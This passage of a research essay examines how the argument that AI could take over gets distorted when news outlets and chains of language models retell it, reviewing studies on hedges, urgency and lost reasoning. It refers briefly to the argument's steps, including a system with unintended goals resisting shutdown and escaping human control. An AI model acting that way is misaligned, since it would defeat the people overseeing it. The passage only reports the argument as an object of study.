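Both reports kept the takeover claim and made it sound more certain. They also kept more of the mechanism than most coverage of the paper did. 24 Chasa includes Hinton's point that a system can be intelligent without sharing human goals, which is close to step one. Both include Christiano's remark that future agents might see people as an obstacle, a version of step two. The difference fits the convergence theory's distinction between clear and vague accounts, since "takeover" leaves little room for interpretation, while listeners can choose what to take from "an explosion in progress, with three kinds of risk".

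The audiences and editors also differ, so clarity may not be the whole explanation. The British newspapers may have made some of the changes.

### When the speaker changes the subject

When a retelling shifts from takeover to jobs, the speaker's own emphasis may have changed. According to Fortune (2026), Hinton's concerns when he left Google in 2023 were largely about bad actors and the loss of human control. By 2025 he was arguing that AI would cause mass unemployment while profits soared, and blaming the economic system. He said "rich people are going to use AI to replace workers".

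Someone who heard Hinton in 2023 and again in 2025 could correctly report that he was worried about jobs. In his Dublin warning, he then put AI takeover first again. Speakers with several worries choose among them for each audience. Researchers should therefore compare a news report with what the speaker said on that occasion, because comparing it with the speaker's best-known argument could lead them to mistake that choice for distortion.

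Fortune is itself retelling Hinton's views, of course, and three years of interviews contain more than one line of argument.

### Studies of larger samples

Counting many messages avoids some of the problems of comparing a few. In *The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence* (2020), Hugo Neri and Fabio Cozman examined Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018. They concluded that discussion of AI risk there was mostly about existential risk, a topic that became popular in late 2014. They also concluded that public statements by experts had driven the discussion, since no real disasters had occurred.

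That seems to conflict with the surveys, in which few people bring up existential risk without a prompt. But people who post about AI risk are not the general public, and they may repeat an expert's phrase without sharing the worry. The study also predates ChatGPT, and most people then had no experience of AI to compare with the experts' claims. By 2026 there were incidents to talk about, and Stan, Exame, Antena 3 and 24 Chasa all used the Hugging Face attack to support a warning from experts.

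Counting topics would also miss most of the changes described above. For example, a program that searched for "control" would classify an uncontrolled pace and an uncontrolled machine as the same risk.

### What published reports leave out

Unlike most people who retell a claim, journalists can reread the original, copy a sentence exactly and correct a mistake afterwards, so they should be much more accurate than someone who half remembers a podcast. The third-hand reports add one or two steps at most, and their writers also had a written text to work from.

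Editors also choose what to publish, and both main cases here involve Hinton, whose name makes a paper newsworthy. If editors prefer frightening stories, published reports will look alarming even when no reporter exaggerates. If they prefer what their readers already care about, the reports will look familiar even when nobody misunderstands the original. Nobody measured what the reporters expected before they read the paper, so we can't use their reports to separate the effect of those expectations from that of a bias toward bad news.

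The thirteen reports are not a random sample, and they aren't independent, because four share one source. They show that a single retelling can remove the takeover claim, sharpen it, or apply the word "control" to something else, but they don't show how often each of these happens.

A better study would start with the originals, including papers and speeches that no outlet covered. For each one, researchers would collect every report and record whether its writer had used the original or another report. Coders who didn't know which was which would then mark the four steps, the hedges and the risk named. Even this study would cover only published retellings, because few people write down what they say when they describe an article to someone else.

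## Chains in which language models do the retelling

Someone can ask a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to summarise a long paper on AI risk. If they then describe the summary to a friend, the model has taken the place of the first listener in the chain. According to *When Generated Information Returns* (2026), online information increasingly passes through language models at several stages, so one model may summarise another model's summary before any person sees it.

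A language model's training makes some wordings and conclusions more likely than others, which could affect a retelling much as a person's expectations do, even though the model has no job to lose or friends to impress. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) describes chains in which researchers asked GPT-4 questions, such as how long men live, and fed its answers back to it. They expected each chain to settle at the model's prior.

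The end of a chain reflects the model's prior only if the model samples from its possible answers. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) distinguishes between models that sample and models that choose deterministically. A chain of listeners who always pick the most likely reading can end far from their prior, so the end of a model chain shows where the model's retellings tend to go, but not necessarily its prior.

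### One hundred steps with Gemini

The most relevant experiments are in *Lost Before Translation*, by Bijean Ghafouri and Emilio Ferrara, which used Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. At each step, a copy of the model with no memory of earlier steps received the latest message and an instruction to share its important parts with the next AI agent. After 100 steps, the model received an instruction to share the result with a human reader. Ghafouri and Ferrara ran 100 chains for each text.

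The first text was an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. On average, about nine of its 26 marked pieces of information survived, and most losses came in the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived. Hedges and disputed claims mostly disappeared after a single step. The final texts had about 50 words.

One final text turned a critic's comparison with another project into a forecast for a library plan. In the article, a councilman who had voted against the plan called its timeline unrealistic and pointed to a parks project that had gone 40% over budget. The final text leaves him out and gives the library plan "a high probability of schedule delays" and possible overruns of up to 40%. It also leaves out the library director's praise and the 35 new jobs, but still mentions that 62% of residents are in favour.

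### Certainty

Ghafouri and Ferrara then wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from extremely hedged to a claim of "mathematical fact". On a scale of assertiveness from 0 to 10, the originals scored between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 steps, the hedged texts had become more assertive and the assertive ones less so. The averages for all ten were around 4.4 and within 0.6 points of one another, which removed 98.5% of the variance between the texts.

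The most assertive texts moved further than the most hedged ones, which Ghafouri and Ferrara interpret as a stronger penalty for overconfidence. But the most assertive texts started 2.8 points from 4.4 (at 7.2) and the most hedged started 2.0 points from it (at 2.4), so any chains that met at 4.4 would show the same difference.

The conclusions did not converge in the same way. The final version of one hedged text reports that sweeteners may not help as much as people hope, because people eat more later in the day. The final version of an assertive text reports that people use sweeteners to cut calories and manage their weight. The two are now worded with about equal confidence but make different claims. The hedged original said only that preferences might "shift elsewhere". The model replaced that with the more specific explanation that people eat more later, which it had probably learned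 in training.

Hedges also disappear quickly in simulated workplaces where AI agents pass a manager's message from one to the next (*EAIR*, 2026). The first summary removed the manager's expression of doubt in 137 of 146 cases, but the scope of the message changed in no more than 3.3% of cases at any step.

The model removes phrases such as "beyond question" as well as hedges, so the retold text can still end up only moderately confident. For an AI takeover argument, the loss of "may" matters more. A careful paper is already hedged, so a chain like this should make its argument sound more certain than it did in the original.

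### Competing arguments

Two more texts each gave four arguments about a policy, two strong and two weak. One was about apartment buildings in areas of single-family homes, the other about whether a university should host a controversial speaker. Ghafouri and Ferrara checked how much of each argument survived by looking for eight words or phrases from it. At the end of the chains, 25% of the phrases from the strong arguments remained, compared with 14% from the weak ones. Most of this gap disappeared when each argument was retold on its own. They conclude that strong arguments crowd out weaker ones, whichever side they support.

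The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Weak arguments lost 15 points under competition and strong ones lost 3, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Ghafouri and Ferrara adapted the strong and weak categories from earlier research on people, then checked their new texts with another language model instead of human judges.

The phrase lists may also favour the strong arguments. The final campus text that Ghafouri and Ferrara showed to readers presents free expression, educational value, physical safety and institutional reputation as four pillars that universities must balance. The free speech list includes both "free expression" and "expression", and the safety list includes both "physical safety" and "safety". If only exact matches count, this text scores two out of eight for each strong argument and one out of eight for each weak one, although it gives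 all four the same space. The gap is 12.5 points, and the average gap for this topic was 13.3.

The clearer result is the loss of reasons. The original explained why hosting the speaker might lead to violence and why a ban might set a bad precedent, but the final text only mentions these topics.

Something similar happened to a text about data privacy that attributed three views to different groups of people. One final version is a numbered list of trade-offs that aren't attributed to anyone. Retelling a takeover argument could likewise reduce a statement that some experts doubt step four to a remark that there are several factors to consider.

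### Emotion

To study emotion, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote several versions of a social media post about leaving a job and moving to Seattle. The most intense version fell from 6.75 to 3.65 on a 7-point scale of emotional intensity. The second most intense fell from 5.05 to 1.50, ending below a version that had started much calmer.

In a second set of posts, each version expressed a different emotion. A separate model then chose the main emotion in each result from a list of five that did not include "neutral". After 100 steps, it still labeled 96% of the anxious posts as anxious and 94% of the angry ones as angry, but only 4% of the disgusted ones as disgusted. Without a neutral option, a flat statement that somebody is worried would count as anxious. The final version of the most intense Seattle post is a similarly flat statement that "the user" feels a mix of excitement and anxiety.

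Telling the model to write for a human reader, as a chatbot does when someone asks it for a summary, had a much larger effect. The share of anxious posts that still counted as anxious fell from 96% to 27%, and 55% now counted as hopeful. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that training to be helpful leads the model to reassure people, though they did not test this.

The mildest post shows that a chain of models can also replace unfamiliar content. The original announced a move to Seattle for a job at a tech company and gave a last working day. In one final version, the user is looking for a home in three named neighbourhoods and needs to be close to the light rail line, though the original mentioned neither housing nor transport. The chain had turned the announcement into the kind of request people bring to an AI assistant.

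### What human readers thought

For each kind of text, about 200 people read either the original or the version written for humans at the end of a chain. They found the retold sweetener texts more credible and were more willing to share them. Credibility ratings rose from 3.42 to 4.31 out of 7 for the assertive text and from 3.78 to 4.42 for the hedged one. But the originals were deliberately strange, with phrases such as "perhaps theoretically possible", and almost any rewriting would have improved them. Readers did not rate the balanced version, so the result may not apply to a well-written article about AI.

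Recall of the library article fell from 81% to 42%, mostly because the retold text left out information, not because readers remembered it poorly. Readers did well on the project's cost (78%) and public support for it (88%), which the final version still included. Almost nobody knew how many jobs the project would create or who had criticised it, because the final version no longer included those details. The question about jobs offered the option that the article did not provide the information, which was true of the retold version but counted as a wrong answer.

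People who read the retold campus text rated safety as more important (4.43 out of 5) than people who read the original (4.00). The two groups' ratings of free speech and educational value did not differ. A shortened text can therefore make a danger seem more important even when it no longer explains that danger.

### An older model that kept the bad news

Three years earlier, *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (Acerbi and Stubbersfield, 2023) had found a preference for bad news in a different model. Acerbi and Stubbersfield gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT stories from five experiments with people. They asked it to shorten each story, then to shorten the result, for three steps in all, and ran five chains per experiment.

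The model kept more negative events than positive ones, as people had. It also tended to resolve ambiguous events negatively, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, which could be help or robbery. In a set of product reports, it kept warnings, such as the risk of a sprained ankle from a running shoe, far more often than other statements. It kept merely unpleasant details only slightly more often than neutral ones. Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute these preferences to the human-written text the model learned from.

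The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which facts survived, while Ghafouri and Ferrara mostly rated how strongly a text expressed a feeling or a claim. A model can keep the sprained ankle and mention it calmly. The library chain did roughly this when it kept the warnings about cost and delay but stated them neutrally. The triclosan measure of alarm counts negative sentences, so a retelling like that could score as more alarming than the original even though it sounds less urgent.

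### Several models and several instructions

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) compared six models from three companies. They ran chains of 50 steps from 20 starting texts, using three instructions: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They measured how rude, positive, difficult and long the texts became.

Their analysis looks for attractors, values towards which texts move wherever they start. An attractor is similar to the stationary distribution of the convergence theory, but it describes a property such as positivity instead of a mix of claims. Perez and colleagues fitted a line to each set of chains:

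$$\text{final value} = I + s \times \text{initial value}$$

The attractor lies at $I/(1-s)$, and its strength is $1-s$. A strength of 0 means that differences between the starting texts persist in full, and a strength of 1 means that they disappear. In the sweetener chains, the gap between the more hedged half and the more assertive half shrank from 3.06 points to 0.25, which gives a rough estimate of about 0.92 for the strength.

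Looser instructions produced stronger attractors, with "continue" having the strongest effect and "rephrase" the weakest. The two looser instructions also made texts more positive, while texts that models only had to rephrase stayed much closer to their original level of positivity. Rude language fell to almost nothing very quickly. Chains of Llama3-8B ended less positive than chains of most other models.

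### Which explanations researchers have tested

The instruction given to the model is the best-tested explanation for differences between studies. The evidence includes the comparison by Perez and colleagues and Ghafouri and Ferrara's last step, which shows that changing the intended reader can turn anxiety into hope. Acerbi and Stubbersfield asked for a shorter story, which mainly leads a model to cut material. Ghafouri and Ferrara asked for the important parts of some "information", which may be why a personal post became a report about a user. According to *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), telling models to relay a message "as accurately as possible" may also make chains look more stable than they otherwise would.

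Safety training could plausibly explain the muted emotion, but there is little evidence for this. Perez and colleagues compared two models before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions. This training seemed to make the texts move more strongly away from rude language but hardly changed how positive they became. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024) reports that 14.6% of human stories follow a gradual fall from good fortune to bad, compared with only 1.3% of GPT-4's. It suggests training on human feedback as one possible cause. Neither study tested whether such training makes a model play down a danger.

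Researchers have not separated the effect of a newer model from the other differences, which would require giving the 2023 stories to a current model with the 2023 instruction. Newer models do worse in some respects. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), the odds that a summary of a medical article contained an overly general conclusion were nearly five times higher for models than for human writers, and the problem was worse in newer models such as ChatGPT-4o. More capable models may still lose less information over a chain of retellings. In *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), recall after six steps differed by 18 to 37 points between weak and strong models.

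Chain length explains some of the differences but probably not the main one. Acerbi and Stubbersfield found that most of the change came in the first step, and the hedges in Ghafouri and Ferrara's study also disappeared almost at once. Anxiety, however, survived 100 steps as a label and then changed in a single step.

Texts may keep degrading along a chain when the task changes from step to step. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, such as one for teenagers, and factual accuracy fell gradually. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), repeated translation distorted texts more in longer chains, and often in chains with more languages or models. Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, which repeated one instruction, lost most of their facts early and then stabilised. Online, one model might summarise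 an article and another turn the summary into a post, which is closer to a chain with changing tasks than to one that repeats an instruction.

### What models may do to a takeover argument

The last column of the table is inference, because all of these chains carried texts about other subjects.

| Part of the argument | Closest result | What may happen |
|---|---|---|
| The takeover claim | A campus text still named all four arguments | Survives as one item in a list of risks |
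| Steps one and two, which explain the danger | The same text had lost the reasons behind those arguments | Disappear early |
| "May", and the experts who doubt step four | Hedges mostly disappeared after one step | Disappear, or become a general remark |
| Urgency | The most intense post fell from 6.75 to 3.65 | Fades, especially in a reply to a person |

An invented final version might read: "Advanced AI presents several risks, including loss of human oversight. Developers must balance innovation, testing and governance." The model's version still contains the takeover claim, but "loss of human oversight" is as easy to misread as "we could lose control", so the next person to retell it could lose the claim.

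Models could also remove only the urgency or only the reasons. Without urgency, the argument might still explain why a system with unintended goals would resist shutdown, but a listener could follow it without feeling any need to repeat it. Without reasons, the listener would hear that experts fear AI could escape human control. That might be alarming enough to repeat, but the listener would have to guess at the cause, as when a human speaker leaves out step one.

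A model could instead repair an argument. The sweetener chain added a reason that was not in the original. Because published versions of the takeover argument are common, a model may have learned all four steps and could supply one that a careless speaker left out. A listener can also ask a model why a system would want power, and may get a better answer than a friend would give.

Testing this would require chains that include both models and people. Some experiments on creative writing already mix the two. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), people and copies of GPT-4o elaborated on one another's stories over 25 rounds. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing* gives people one task (planning, writing, reviewing or revising) in an otherwise automated process. To study a takeover argument, researchers could have some participants read the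 original and others read a model's summary, then ask both groups to explain the argument to someone else.
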